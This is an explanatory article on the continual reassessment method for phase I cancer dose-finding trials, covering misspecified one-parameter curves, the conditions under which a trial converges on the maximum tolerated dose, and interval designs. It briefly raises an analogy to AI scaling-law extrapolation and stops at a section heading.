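# Wrong dose-toxicity curves in model-based dose escalation, and what they imply for scaling AI by extrapolated curves

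## How a model-based trial chooses the next dose

Model-based dose escalation is a way of running the first trials of a cancer drug in patients. Statisticians assume a curve that links the dose to the chance of serious side effects, refit it to the results after each small group of patients, and use it to pick the next group's dose. The best-known design is the continual reassessment method (CRM), introduced in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). Its assumed curve is almost never right at every dose. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher, who invented the method, accepted this from the start, reasoning that a trial needs the curve to be right only near the dose it is meant to find.

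### What a phase I trial looks for

Phase I cancer trials have traditionally looked for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, a practice that comes from chemotherapy. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010) write in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* that, for most chemotherapy drugs, a higher dose causes side effects in more patients but may also help more of them, so a dose with no side effects would probably have no effect on the cancer either.

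A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect that investigators decide before the trial is serious enough to count against a dose. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the drug rViscumin. Its DLTs were any grade 4 event affecting the blood and any other event of grade 3 or worse, on a scale where grade 5 is death. Nausea, vomiting and fever did not count if doctors could control them quickly.

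The target toxicity rate, written theta, is the share of patients with a DLT that the investigators are willing to accept. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* (Wages and Petroni, 2018) gives its usual range as 20 to 33%. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the tested dose whose true DLT rate is closest to theta. Clinicians often use the term more loosely for the highest dose with acceptable side effects, but a statistical design needs a numerical definition. A trial tests only a few doses (the median was five in a review of 197 trials that Wheeler and colleagues cite), so even the MTD may have a true DLT rate that isn't close to theta. Patients enter in cohorts, usually of one to three people, and everyone in a cohort receives the same dose before the investigators decide on the next one.

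The MTD matters less for newer drugs. According to *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), many drugs aimed at a specific molecular pathway work about as well below the MTD as at it, and patients may have to tolerate them for years. The FDA now asks companies to compare several dosages before approval. Most trials still look for the MTD. This was the aim of 97.7% of the papers selected for *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review covering 2020 to 2022.

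The traditional method for finding the MTD, the 3+3 design, uses no curve. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a DLT, the next three receive a higher one. If one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose. Two or more DLTs at a dose end the trial, and the next lower dose becomes the MTD. Each decision depends only on the patients at the current dose, and the rule has no target rate. The 2020–2022 review still found the 3+3 in 74% of trials, down from 88% in an earlier review. Cheung (2010) explains in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* that models are attractive because they borrow information across doses, which matters a good deal when a trial has only a few dozen patients.

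### One cycle of the CRM

The CRM starts from a skeleton, a list of toxicity probabilities p_1 < p_2 < … < p_k that the investigators assume for the k doses before the trial. These may be the clinicians' guesses, or numbers that a statistician picked because they make the design perform well in simulations. The calculation uses the skeleton in place of the physical doses in milligrams.

The working model, the family of curves that the design fits, then lets the whole skeleton move up or down together. In the power model the probability of a DLT at dose i is

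p_i^a

with a single unknown exponent a, greater than zero. At a = 1 the model gives back the skeleton. Because every p_i lies between 0 and 1, a larger a lowers the estimated toxicity at every dose and a smaller a raises it, while the order of the doses stays the same. (Many papers write the exponent as exp(a), so that a can be any number. Here a is the exponent itself.)

Suppose that n_i patients have received dose i and y_i of them had a DLT. Each patient is a yes-or-no outcome, so the likelihood of the results so far is, up to a constant, the product over all doses of

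(p_i^a)^(y_i) × (1 − p_i^a)^(n_i − y_i).

Statisticians estimate a from this in one of two ways. Maximum likelihood takes the value of a that makes the product largest. It works only once at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not. If nobody has had a DLT, the likelihood keeps growing as a grows, and the estimated probability of a DLT falls toward zero at every dose. Trials that use maximum likelihood therefore have a first stage that raises the dose by a simple rule until the first DLT. The Bayesian method multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution on a and takes the mean of the resulting posterior distribution. This gives a usable estimate from the first patient on, though at that point the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

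With an estimate â in hand, the next cohort receives the dose i that minimises

|p_i^â − theta|,

the distance between estimated toxicity and target. The cycle repeats until the planned number of patients has been treated or a stopping rule ends the trial, and the final recommendation is the dose that one more patient would have received. O'Quigley and Conaway give this an ethical reading, in that each patient gets what would have been the recommended dose had the trial ended just before that patient arrived.

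### An update by hand

Suppose a trial has five doses, with a skeleton of 0.05, 0.12, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55 and a target toxicity rate of 25%. These numbers come from a textbook example by Cheung, which Brock reproduces in *Continual Reassessment Method*, a guide to trial software, but the patients here are invented.

Three patients receive dose 2 and none has a DLT. Maximum likelihood has nothing to work with yet, so the investigators go up one level by rule. Of the next three patients, at dose 3, one has a DLT. The likelihood is now

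(1 − 0.12^a)^3 × 0.25^a × (1 − 0.25^a)^2.

To find its peak, take the logarithm and set the slope to zero. With −ln 0.25 = 1.386 and −ln 0.12 = 2.120, that gives

1.386 = 2 × 1.386 × 0.25^a / (1 − 0.25^a) + 3 × 2.120 × 0.12^a / (1 − 0.12^a).

The left side is the pull of the one DLT towards a smaller exponent, which means a more toxic drug, and the right side is the opposite pull of the five patients without a DLT. The right side is 1.79 at a = 1, which is larger than the left side, and 1.19 at a = 1.2, which is smaller. The two sides are equal at about a = 1.12. Dose 3 then has an estimated toxicity of 21%, the closest of any dose to 25%, so the next three patients also receive it. Two of them have a DLT, and the same calculation on all nine patients gives an exponent of about 0.72.

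| Dose | Skeleton (a = 1) | After 6 patients, 1 DLT (a = 1.12) | After 9 patients, 3 DLTs (a = 0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 12% | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 52% |
| 5 | 55% | 51% | 65% |

The fourth cohort goes down to dose 2. All three DLTs happened at dose 3, but the estimates for every dose have changed. The estimate for dose 5 rose from 51% to 65% although nobody has taken it, and the estimate for dose 2 more than doubled although none of the three patients there had a DLT. The results at dose 2 also lower the estimate for dose 3 to 37%, although half of the six patients there had a DLT. The estimates change together because they all depend on the single parameter a. How much a result at one dose changes the estimates for the others depends entirely on the spacing of the skeleton, which the investigators assumed before the trial began.

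With so few patients, the estimation method can matter as much as the data. Brock fits the power model, with the same skeleton and target, to five patients. The two at dose 3 and the one at dose 4 had no DLT, and one of the two at dose 5 had a DLT. With a prior centred on the skeleton, the exponent is about 1.66 and the estimated DLT probabilities are 22% at dose 4 and 37% at dose 5, so the next patient would receive dose 4. Maximum likelihood on the same data gives an exponent of about 2.03 and estimates of 16% and 30%, so the next patient would receive dose 5.

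Reclassifying one patient's side effect can also change the next dose. In the rViscumin trial, patient 26 had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at 4,800 ng/kg. The safety committee then reviewed the only earlier DLT, in patient 11, and decided it didn't count as one because it had resolved on the day it occurred. Based on the revised estimates, patient 27 received a higher dose of 5,600 ng/kg, with an estimated DLT risk of 21% against a target of 20%.

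### Why the original authors used one parameter

A curve with one adjustable number describes a drug's toxicity only crudely. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher defended its use by arguing that the shape of the whole dose-toxicity curve is "of little interest" in these trials, which aim to find a dose with the target toxicity and treat as many patients as possible at that dose. A model for that purpose has to approximate the truth only near the target dose. Wages and Petroni add that the 1990 paper also discussed two-parameter models, but concentrated on the simpler ones because they tended to be better at identifying the correct MTD.

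O'Quigley and Conaway work through a simulated trial in which the model came to fit well at the MTD but poorly at the lowest and highest doses. The six doses had true toxicities of 3, 22, 45, 60, 80 and 95%, and the target was 20%, so dose 2 was the MTD. The skeleton was 0.04, 0.07, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70, which greatly understated the toxicity of dose 2. After nine patients, two of whom had DLTs at dose 3, the fitted exponent was 0.715 and dose 2 was closest to the target, with an estimate of 15%. The trial stayed at dose 2, and after 16 patients the estimate there was 21.2%, very close to the true 22%, though the 90% confidence interval ran from 7 to 39%. That estimate implies an exponent of about 0.58, which puts dose 1 at 15% when its true toxicity was 3%, and dose 6 at 81% when its true toxicity was 95%. These errors did not matter because neither dose was going to be recommended.

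The argument does not cover the start of a trial, when the investigators do not yet know where the target region is. Until patients have been treated there, the curve has to predict from doses outside it, and a one-parameter model is least suited to that use. Wheeler and colleagues report a case from a leukaemia trial of the drug ssHHT, which had five doses, a target of 33% and a one-parameter logistic curve in place of the power model. The first three patients received the lowest dose, 0.5 mg/m² a day, and had no DLTs. The refitted model then recommended the highest dose, 6 mg/m², for the next cohort, twelve times as much. The investigators refused and gave 3 mg/m², where one patient in three had a DLT. The trial ended after 18 patients with 5 mg/m² as its MTD. Many trials now forbid skipping an untested dose when escalating, which limits the damage from a bad extrapolation but does not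 improve the curve.

### When no exponent fits

A working model is misspecified when no value of its parameters reproduces the true toxicity at every dose. Enrolling more patients would fix a small sample, but not misspecification. It narrows the uncertainty about the parameter *a*, but no value of *a* is right for every dose.

A two-dose example shows how the model can match the true toxicity at one dose and be wrong at the other. Suppose the skeleton is 0.09 and 0.25, and the true toxicities R_1 and R_2 are 0.09 and 0.50. An exponent of 1 matches dose 1 but puts dose 2 at 25%, half its true toxicity. An exponent of 0.5 matches dose 2, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.50, but it puts dose 1 at 30%, more than three times its true toxicity. Any exponent in between is wrong at both doses. If the target is 25% and the trial has so far treated many patients, all at dose 1, the fitted exponent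 will be close to 1 and the model will put dose 2 close to the target, even though half of the patients who receive it will have a DLT.

The power model can always match one dose at a time. The exponent that does so for dose i is

a_i = ln R_i / ln p_i,

and the model is correctly specified only if all the a_i are equal. In the six-dose trial above they run from 1.09 at the lowest dose to 0.14 at the highest, and the CRM found the MTD anyway. With real drugs nobody knows the R_i, but there is no reason to expect a list of prior guesses to be off by exactly the same exponent at every dose.

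When the curve is wrong, the practical questions are whether the design still ends at the MTD and, if not, how far off it can end. According to Cheung, the CRM converges on the MTD as the number of patients grows without limit (a property called consistency) under certain misspecifications, but not in general. A related problem has appeared in artificial intelligence. Developers fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources spent on training it, and can use fitted curves of this kind to judge how far a larger system would be from a dangerous level of ability. Whether the theory of wrong dose-toxicity curves can help someone decide how far to scale an AI system depends on what lets the CRM find the MTD despite a wrong curve, and on whether AI development has anything like it.

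## When a wrong curve still leads to the right dose

If a trial treats many patients at dose i alone, the fitted exponent approaches a_i = ln R_i / ln p_i, the value at which the model matches the true toxicity of that dose. With this exponent the model also estimates the toxicity of every other dose, and the estimate closest to the target may belong to a dose other than i. In *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs* (2018, a version of an article first published in 2011), Oron, Azriel and Hoff say that dose i "nominates" the dose the model would then recommend. In a very long trial, the final dose depends on which doses nominate which.

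### Finding the nominated dose

Take a trial with five doses, a target toxicity rate of 30% and a skeleton of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80. Oron and colleagues give this skeleton, citing a sarcoma trial, as an example of a common choice. Each value of the exponent leads to one recommended dose. The recommendation passes from one dose to the next at the exponent b where their two estimates are equally far from the target, one below it and one above:

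p_(i−1)^b + p_i^b = 2 × theta = 0.60.

For doses 3 and 4 the solution is exactly 1, because 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. A numerical search gives the other three boundaries.

| Fitted exponent | Recommended dose |
|---|---|
| Below 0.459 | 1 |
| 0.459 to 0.628 | 2 |
| 0.628 to 1.000 | 3 |
| 1.000 to 2.866 | 4 |
| Above 2.866 | 5 |

If dose 2 has a true toxicity of 15%, for example, its exponent is ln 0.15 / ln 0.10 = 0.82. This is between 0.628 and 1.000, so the curve with this exponent leads to dose 3.

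The next table does the same for every dose under three invented sets of true toxicities (truths A, B and C). Dose 3 is the MTD in each set, and no set has a single exponent that fits every dose. Each cell gives the true toxicity, the exponent that reproduces it and the nominated dose.

| Dose | Truth A | Truth B | Truth C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6%, 0.94, dose 3 | 6%, 0.94, dose 3 | 6%, 0.94, dose 3 |
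| 2 | 15%, 0.82, dose 3 | 15%, 0.82, dose 3 | 12%, 0.92, dose 3 |
| 3 (MTD) | 30%, 0.75, dose 3 | 30%, 0.75, dose 3 | 19%, 1.03, dose 4 |
| 4 | 50%, 0.76, dose 3 | 38%, 1.06, dose 4 | 45%, 0.87, dose 3 |
| 5 | 70%, 1.60, dose 4 | 55%, 2.68, dose 4 | 70%, 1.60, dose 4 |

Under truths A and B, dose 3 has exactly the target toxicity. Under truth C, no dose matches the target exactly, but dose 3 is the MTD because its toxicity of 19% is 11 points below the target, while dose 4's 45% is 15 points above it.

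### The 1996 proof and its strong condition

Shen and O'Quigley published the first proof that the CRM can converge on the MTD with a wrong curve. Chen and Mozgunov (2024), in *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions*, write out the assumptions behind it. Several are regularity conditions that the power model meets without difficulty:

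- Every curve in the family rises with dose, and a change in the parameter moves the estimates for all doses in the same direction.
- Each dose's term in the likelihood equation is continuous in the parameter and either always rises or always falls with it, so the equation cannot have two solutions.
- The parameter lies in a finite interval.

The true toxicities must also rise from dose to dose and lie strictly between 0 and 1. Chen and Mozgunov's version requires the MTD to have exactly the target toxicity, while O'Quigley and Conaway's account only requires the MTD's toxicity to be as close to the target as the available doses allow.

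The demanding assumption is that the exponent matching the model to the true toxicity rate at any single dose would also make the model recommend the MTD. With the skeleton above and dose 3 as the MTD, all five exponents would have to lie between 0.628 and 1.000.

This is enough because, with enough patients, the exponent fitted to the pooled results lies between the smallest and largest a_i for the doses given. An exponent below all of them would overestimate toxicity at every dose, and one above all of them would underestimate it at every dose. So if all the a_i lie in the range that leads to dose 3, the pooled exponent does too, regardless of how many patients received each dose.

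Truth A fails this test because dose 5 nominates dose 4. For dose 5 to nominate dose 3, the true toxicity of dose 5 would have to be between 80 and 87%, but under truth A it is 70%. It seems odd that a guarantee for dose 3 depends on the exact toxicity of a dose that causes DLTs in most patients who take it. Oron's doctoral thesis, *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (2008), describes the condition as covering only models that are "mildly misspecified".

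### The funnelling condition

Cheung and Chappell (2002), in *A Simple Technique to Evaluate Model Sensitivity in the Continual Reassessment Method*, proposed a much weaker condition, called funnelling. It requires the MTD to nominate itself, every lower dose to nominate some dose above itself, and every higher dose to nominate some dose below itself. A dose far from the MTD may nominate the wrong dose, as long as the nominated dose lies in the direction of the MTD. Truth A satisfies this condition, since dose 5 nominates dose 4 and dose 4 nominates dose 3.

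Cheung and Chappell tested the idea in simulations but did not prove it. Oron and colleagues found the condition far more realistic than the strong one, but were unsure whether anyone could prove that it guaranteed convergence. Azriel, one of that group, then proved the conjecture in *A note on the robustness of the continual reassessment method* (2012).

Funnelling works because of what new patients do to the pooled estimate. O'Quigley and Conaway write the equation that determines the estimate as a sum over doses. For the power model, it simplifies to

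Σ π_i × w_i × (R_i − p_i^a) = 0, with w_i = −ln p_i / (1 − p_i^a),

where π_i is the share of patients who have received dose i. (In a real trial the observed DLT rates stand in for the R_i, and the difference vanishes as the trial grows.) The terms in brackets are the model's errors. The estimate is the exponent at which errors in one direction balance errors in the other, with more weight on the doses that more patients have received. As patients accumulate at one dose, its share grows and the estimate moves towards the exponent that fits that dose.

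Suppose, as an extreme case under truth A, that every patient so far has received dose 5. The estimate is then close to 1.60, so the model recommends dose 4. Results from patients at dose 4 pull the estimate down towards 0.76, past 1.000, the boundary between doses 4 and 3. At an exponent of 1, the model overestimates the toxicity of dose 5 by 10 points (80% against a true 70%) and underestimates that of dose 4 by 10 points (40% against a true 50%). After weighting, these errors cancel, and the estimate equals 1.000, when there are about 7.3 patients at dose 4 for every 10 at dose 5. A few more patients at dose 4 take the estimate below 1.000, and the next patients receive dose 3. Their results pull the estimate further down towards 0.75, which is still in the range for dose 3, so the trial stays at that dose apart from chance fluctuations, which shrink as the trial goes on.

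Suppose that results at a low dose lead the model to recommend a dose above the MTD, and results at that higher dose lead it to recommend the low one. A long trial still can't jump back and forth over the MTD forever, because each new patient is a smaller fraction of the total and changes the estimate by less. To get from the range of exponents for the high dose to the range for the low one, the estimate has to pass through the range for the MTD. While it is there, patients receive the MTD, and their results pull the estimate towards an exponent inside that range.

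The six-dose trial from O'Quigley and Conaway, whose MTD was dose 2, is such a case. With that trial's skeleton and target, dose 1 nominates dose 3, while doses 3 to 6 all nominate dose 1. Only the MTD nominates the MTD, so the strong condition fails about as badly as it can. But dose 2 nominates itself, dose 1 nominates a dose above itself, and doses 3 to 6 nominate a dose below themselves. Azriel's result therefore applies, and a long trial would have ended at dose 2 whatever happened to its first few patients.

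More simply, the condition is that the MTD is the only dose that nominates itself. Oron and colleagues list three ways for the CRM to lose its guarantee: the MTD fails to nominate itself, another dose nominates itself, or a dose nominates one in the wrong direction. In thousands of randomly generated curves, they never saw the third failure without one of the first two.

A dose other than the MTD can break the funnelling condition only by nominating itself. A dose below the MTD could nominate a still lower dose only if its own toxicity were above the target. The MTD is more toxic, so it would then be even further above the target and could not be the closest dose to it. The same argument in reverse covers doses above the MTD.

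For the five-dose example, the two conditions translate into ranges for the true toxicities.

| Dose | Range for the strong condition | Range for funnelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 15% | Below 25% |
| 2 | 10 to 24% | Below 24% |
| 3 (MTD) | 20 to 36% | 20 to 36% |
| 4 | 40 to 56% | Above 40% |
| 5 | 80 to 87% | Above 53% |

The strong condition sets upper and lower limits on the toxicity of every dose. Funnelling sets both limits only for the MTD. It requires lower doses to be safe enough, and higher doses toxic enough, for the model to distinguish them from the MTD, which is easier to satisfy when the true curve is steeper. If dose 5 caused DLTs in 99% of patients, it would violate the strong condition but not funnelling.

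These results concern the maximum-likelihood version of the CRM. In the Bayesian version, the prior also affects the estimate, but its influence fades as patients accumulate.

### Two doses that nominate themselves

Truth B differs from truth A only at the top two doses. Dose 4 causes DLTs in 38% of patients instead of 50%, and dose 5 in 55% instead of 70%. Dose 4's rate is now just below the 40% that funnelling requires. The model matches this rate with an exponent of 1.06, which gives an estimate of 18% for dose 3. Dose 4 is 8 points from the 30% target and dose 3 appears to be 12 points from it, so the model keeps recommending dose 4.

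The model estimates dose 4 correctly but gets dose 3 wrong. Dose 3 has a true toxicity of exactly 30%, and the trial can't discover the error while all its patients receive dose 4. If the trial had spent the same time at dose 3, the fitted exponent would have been 0.75. The model would then have put dose 4 at 50%, well above its true 38%, and recommended staying at dose 3. At either dose, the results lead the model to keep recommending that dose, and early results determine which one the trial ends at.

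A trial is more likely to leave dose 4 than dose 3. A trial that has spent most of its time at dose 3 moves to dose 4 only if the observed DLT rate at dose 3 is below about 20%, when the true rate is 30%. It moves from dose 4 to dose 3 only if the observed rate at dose 4 is above about 40%, when the true rate is 38%. That can easily happen by chance, because the standard error of the observed rate does not shrink to 2 points until nearly 600 patients have taken dose 4. Most trials that reach dose 4 early would therefore probably leave it again. Still, the observed rate has some chance of staying below 40% forever, and this chance grows with each patient treated at dose 4 without the rate crossing 40%. If it never does, the CRM gives every later patient a dose with 38% toxicity when one with 30% is available.

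### No dose that nominates itself

Under truth C, the trial keeps switching between doses 3 and 4 and never settles. At dose 3, 19% of patients have a DLT, and the estimate rises towards 1.03. When it passes 1.000, the model recommends dose 4. At dose 4, 45% of patients have a DLT, and the estimate falls towards 0.87. When it drops below 1.000, the model recommends dose 3 again.

Because the estimated exponent has to stay around 1.000, the sum over doses gives the long-run share of patients at each dose. At that exponent, the model overestimates the toxicity of dose 3 by 1 percentage point and underestimates the toxicity of dose 4 by 5. These errors balance when about 79% of patients receive dose 3 and 21% receive dose 4, which gives an overall DLT rate of about 24%. A trial stopped at an arbitrary late point would therefore recommend dose 3 about four times in five and dose 4 otherwise,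 and doubling the number of patients would not improve these odds.

This kind of failure can happen only when no dose has exactly the target toxicity. If the MTD has exactly that toxicity, a model fitted to the toxicity at the MTD gives an estimate there equal to the target, so it recommends the MTD. In real trials, an exact match would be a coincidence.

Truth C is in one respect less harmful than truth B. Under truth C, the trial keeps returning to both doses, so their observed DLT rates approach 19% and 45%, and comparing them directly with the target would lead to dose 3. The recommendation, however, comes from the one-parameter curve, which cannot match both rates at once. Under truth B, a trial stuck at dose 4 has only a limited number of results from dose 3, and no analysis can reliably make up for the missing ones.

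Truth C also complicates the defence in *Continual reassessment method* that the model only has to fit near the target dose. With an exponent of 1, the model is within 5 points of truth C at each of the first four doses and 10 points off at dose 5. The trial does not converge, even though most people would call that a good approximation, including around the target. Under truth A, the exponent that fits the MTD puts dose 5 at 85% when its true toxicity is 70%, but the trial still converges. The size of the errors matters less than whether they move a dose across one of the boundaries. If dose 3 had a true toxicity of 21% instead of 19% under truth C, its exponent would be 0.97, the model with that exponent would recommend dose 3, and the funnelling condition would hold.

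### The claim that the CRM is "consistent under misspecification"

Later writers have often cited Shen and O'Quigley's 1996 paper, "Consistency of continual reassessment method under model misspecification", as if it showed that the CRM finds the MTD whatever the true curve. Oron and colleagues object to this reading because the result requires restrictive conditions, which they think real trials seldom meet. They read the paper as extending a standard result for correct models to models that are very slightly wrong.

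According to O'Quigley and Conaway, the 1996 paper's results for much broader conditions guarantee only that the trial converges to some dose with toxicity not far from the MTD's, though not necessarily to the MTD itself. Truth B fits this description, since 38% is not very far from 30%. Truth C shows that even convergence to some dose requires conditions. After Azriel's proof, a fair summary is that the CRM converges on the MTD if the MTD is the only dose that the model recommends when fitted to that dose's own true toxicity rate. Otherwise, how far from the target the CRM can end up depends on the indifference interval, a band of toxicity rates around the target whose width follows from the skeleton.

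O'Quigley and Conaway report that when a trial using a wrong curve does converge to the MTD, its estimate of toxicity at the recommended dose is as precise, in large samples, as if every patient had received the MTD. With n patients, the standard error is approximately the square root of R(1 − R)/n, where R is the true toxicity of the MTD. If R is 30% and n is 100, this is about 4.6 percentage points. The precision makes sense because once nearly all the patients have taken the same dose, a curve with one free parameter does little more than reproduce the share of them who had a DLT.

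Oron and colleagues argue that convergence matters even in trials that enrol a few dozen patients, because all dose-finding designs rely on a mechanism that corrects itself towards the target. If the mechanism would fail under realistic conditions even with unlimited patients, they see no reason to trust it with a few. They require a design to converge before anyone looks at its small-sample performance, though convergence does not guarantee good results in small trials.

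Chen and Mozgunov offer some evidence for this from simulated trials of drug combinations. In such trials, the CRM also has to work out which combinations are more toxic than others, which it does by choosing among several candidate orderings. They simulated 60-patient trials of nine combinations under nine scenarios. In one scenario, where a commonly recommended set of six orderings did particularly badly, it led to the right combination in 15% of trials, compared with 26% for six orderings they chose using consistency conditions. Averaged over all nine scenarios, the rates were 30% and 31%.

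### No design settles on the MTD for every curve

A better skeleton could fix the problem under truth B or truth C, but no skeleton works for every increasing curve. In *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) prove that no design, with or without a model, can be certain for every increasing curve to reach a point after which it gives every patient the MTD. In the 2011 journal version, they call this goal "infeasible". A design that always gives the next patient the estimated MTD, as the CRM does, therefore cannot be consistent for every increasing curve, because if its estimates settled on the MTD, its doses would too.

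The proof compares truth A with a curve that differs only at dose 3, where toxicity is 48% instead of 30%. Dose 2 is the MTD under the altered curve, because its toxicity of 15% is 15 points from the target, while 48% is 18 points away. If a design is certain to settle on dose 2 under this curve, then for some number n there must be a positive probability that it gives only dose 2 from patient n onwards.

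A trial of that kind includes a limited number of patients at dose 3. Their outcomes could also have occurred if the true toxicity there were 30%, though with a different probability. Everything else in the trial is equally likely under both curves. So under truth A, where the MTD is dose 3, the design also has a positive probability of staying at dose 2 forever. Once a design stops assigning patients to a dose, it has to rely on the results already collected there, which may reflect bad luck.

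The CRM with the skeleton above is certain to settle on dose 3 under truth A, so it must fail under the altered curve. The altered dose 3 has an exponent of 0.456, slightly below the boundary of 0.459, and nominates dose 1. Dose 2 nominates dose 3. No dose nominates itself, and the trial moves between doses 2 and 3 indefinitely, with a little over half of the patients at dose 2. Azriel's guarantee covers only the curves that funnel, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result. For those curves, the one-parameter model lets results at one dose correct a mistaken estimate at another.

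Cheung shows that a similar design without a curve can get stuck at too low a dose. The target is 20%, patients enter in pairs, and each pair receives the dose whose observed DLT rate is closest to the target. (If a lower dose shows a higher rate than a higher dose, the design pools the two.) Suppose the first pair has no DLTs at dose 1, and one patient in the second pair has a DLT at dose 2. The observed rate at dose 2 is then 50%, so the next pair goes back to dose 1. The trial stays there even through a long series of patients without DLTs, because their results can't lower the estimate for dose 2. If dose 2 is the MTD, with a true toxicity of 20%, Cheung calculates that the probability of getting stuck at dose 1 is at least 0.36, which is the probability of one or more DLTs in the first pair at dose 2. The CRM would have gone back up, because every patient without a DLT at dose 1 also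 lowers its estimate for dose 2.

A design can avoid the limit if it keeps treating some patients at a second dose. Azriel and colleagues study Mukerjee's 1981 method, which treats patients in pairs, giving one the highest dose that seems to be below the target and the other the next dose up. They prove that its estimate converges on the MTD for every increasing curve. Under truth C, it would keep treating half its patients at dose 4, where 45% have a DLT, while the CRM would keep treating about 21% of its patients there. They also propose a randomised design that gives the MTD with a probability approaching 1 but never completely stops giving the neighbouring dose. They simulated trials of up to 500 patients, using two true curves with two targets each. In the large trials, the CRM did well only in the one case that met Cheung and Chappell's conditions.

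Mukerjee's design and the randomised one both give some patients a dose other than the one that looks best on the evidence so far. Azriel and colleagues quote Shu and O'Quigley, who consider this unacceptable in a trial with human patients. They reply that it is not obvious that investigators should have to give every patient the dose that looks best. Investigators who accept that requirement can be certain of reaching the MTD only if the true curve suits their skeleton.

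## How often the conditions hold, and how designers limit the error

Nobody can check the funnelling condition for a real drug, because that would require knowing the true toxicity of every dose. Oron and colleagues therefore generated random dose-toxicity curves and counted how many met the conditions. They drew 2,500 curves each for trials with five and ten doses, with a target toxicity rate of 30%. For five doses, they used the same skeleton of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 as in the example above. The skeleton and a dose's true toxicity determine which dose the model would select based on that dose alone, so they did not need to simulate any patients.

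| Result for the CRM | 5 doses | 10 doses |
|---|---|---|
| All doses nominate the MTD (strong condition) | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Only the funnelling condition holds | 25.0% | 44.4% |
| Several doses nominate themselves | 56.3% | 41.4% |
| No dose nominates itself | 17.0% | 13.4% |

Azriel's later proof covers the second row as well as the first, so the CRM is certain to converge on the MTD for 26.7% of the five-dose curves and 45.2% of the ten-dose curves. Most of the other curves resemble truth B, where the trial may settle on a dose next to the MTD.

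The few curves that met the strong condition were already close to the model. Oron and colleagues fitted the model to the true toxicity of the MTD and measured its overall distance from the true curve. On average, this distance was about half as large for these curves as for the rest with five doses, and about a third as large with ten.

### What the random curves assume

Each curve came from a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a total of 1 into random parts. The parts are the increases in toxicity from one dose to the next, so every curve rises. The researchers varied the settings of the distribution to get different shapes. They also limited the increases to exclude curves on which neighbouring doses have almost the same toxicity or differ greatly.

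The percentages therefore describe curves that three statisticians considered realistic, and real drugs may differ. The limits on how much toxicity increases between neighbouring doses probably affect the results. When two doses have nearly equal toxicity close to the target, the CRM would usually keep recommending whichever one it was already giving, so leaving out such pairs makes it look better. The effect of leaving out large jumps is harder to predict, because a steep curve widens the difference in toxicity between the MTD and its neighbours but may also have no dose near the target. The results also depend on the skeleton, and the one used for five doses has a weakness at its top two doses.

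### A rule that uses no curve

Oron and colleagues tested an interval design on the same curves. This kind of design compares the observed DLT rate at the current dose with a fixed interval around the target, such as 20 to 40%. The next cohort receives the next higher dose if the rate is at or below the lower end, the next lower dose if it is at or above the upper end, and the same dose otherwise. Results at other doses do not affect the decision, apart from occasional corrections when the observed DLT rate is higher at a lower dose than at a higher one.

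The researchers proved that an interval design settles on the MTD with probability 1 if the MTD's true toxicity is inside the interval and no other dose's toxicity is inside it or exactly at one of its ends. If every dose's toxicity is above the interval, the design settles on the lowest dose, and if every dose's toxicity is below it, on the highest. In both cases that dose is the MTD. If several doses have toxicities inside the interval, the trial settles on one of them, but not necessarily on the MTD. If none does and the target lies between the toxicities of the lowest and highest doses, the trial alternates forever between the two doses on either side of the interval.

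The proof relies on the observed DLT rate at a dose approaching the true rate if the trial keeps returning to that dose. Suppose a trial visited only doses above the MTD from some point on. The observed rate at the lowest of these doses would eventually stay above the interval, and the rule would send the next cohort to a lower dose, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a trial that visits only doses below the MTD. So the trial keeps returning to the MTD until the observed rate there stays inside the interval, and after that it never leaves. *Statistical Frameworks for Oncology Dose-Finding Designs with Late-Onset Toxicities* (2020) repeats this proof for interval designs in general.

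Unlike the curve-free design in Cheung's example, an interval design would not get stuck at dose 1. It returns to dose 2 and gets new results there whenever the observed toxicity rate at dose 1 is below the interval.

| Doses and interval | Certain to reach the MTD | Several doses inside | No dose inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doses, 20 to 40% | 36.2% | 56.2% | 7.6% |
| 5 doses, 25 to 35% | 53.9% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
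| 10 doses, 20 to 40% | 7.0% | 92.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 doses, 25 to 35% | 41.8% | 53.6% | 4.6% |

Oron and colleagues conclude that random curves meet the conditions for the interval design far more often than those for the CRM, which is true if only the CRM's strong condition counts. Funnelling should also count, given Azriel's proof. Random curves then meet the interval design's conditions more often than the CRM's with five doses (36.2% or 53.9%, against 26.7%) but less often with ten (7.0% or 41.8%, against 45.2%). Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2011) write in the abstract of the journal version, *Dose-finding designs*, that the interval design succeeds "still less than half the time", which is true in three of these four settings.

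*Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (2013) points out that the choice of interval is critical because it alone determines every change of dose. Oron and colleagues advise aiming for exactly one dose inside the interval or, if in doubt, several rather than none. Their rule of thumb is a total width of 1 divided by the number of doses. For a 30% target, that gives 20 to 40% with five doses and 25 to 35% with ten. With five doses, the narrower interval was certain to reach the MTD on more of the curves, but it left about a third of the curves with no dose for the trial to settle on.

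### How the indifference interval follows from the skeleton

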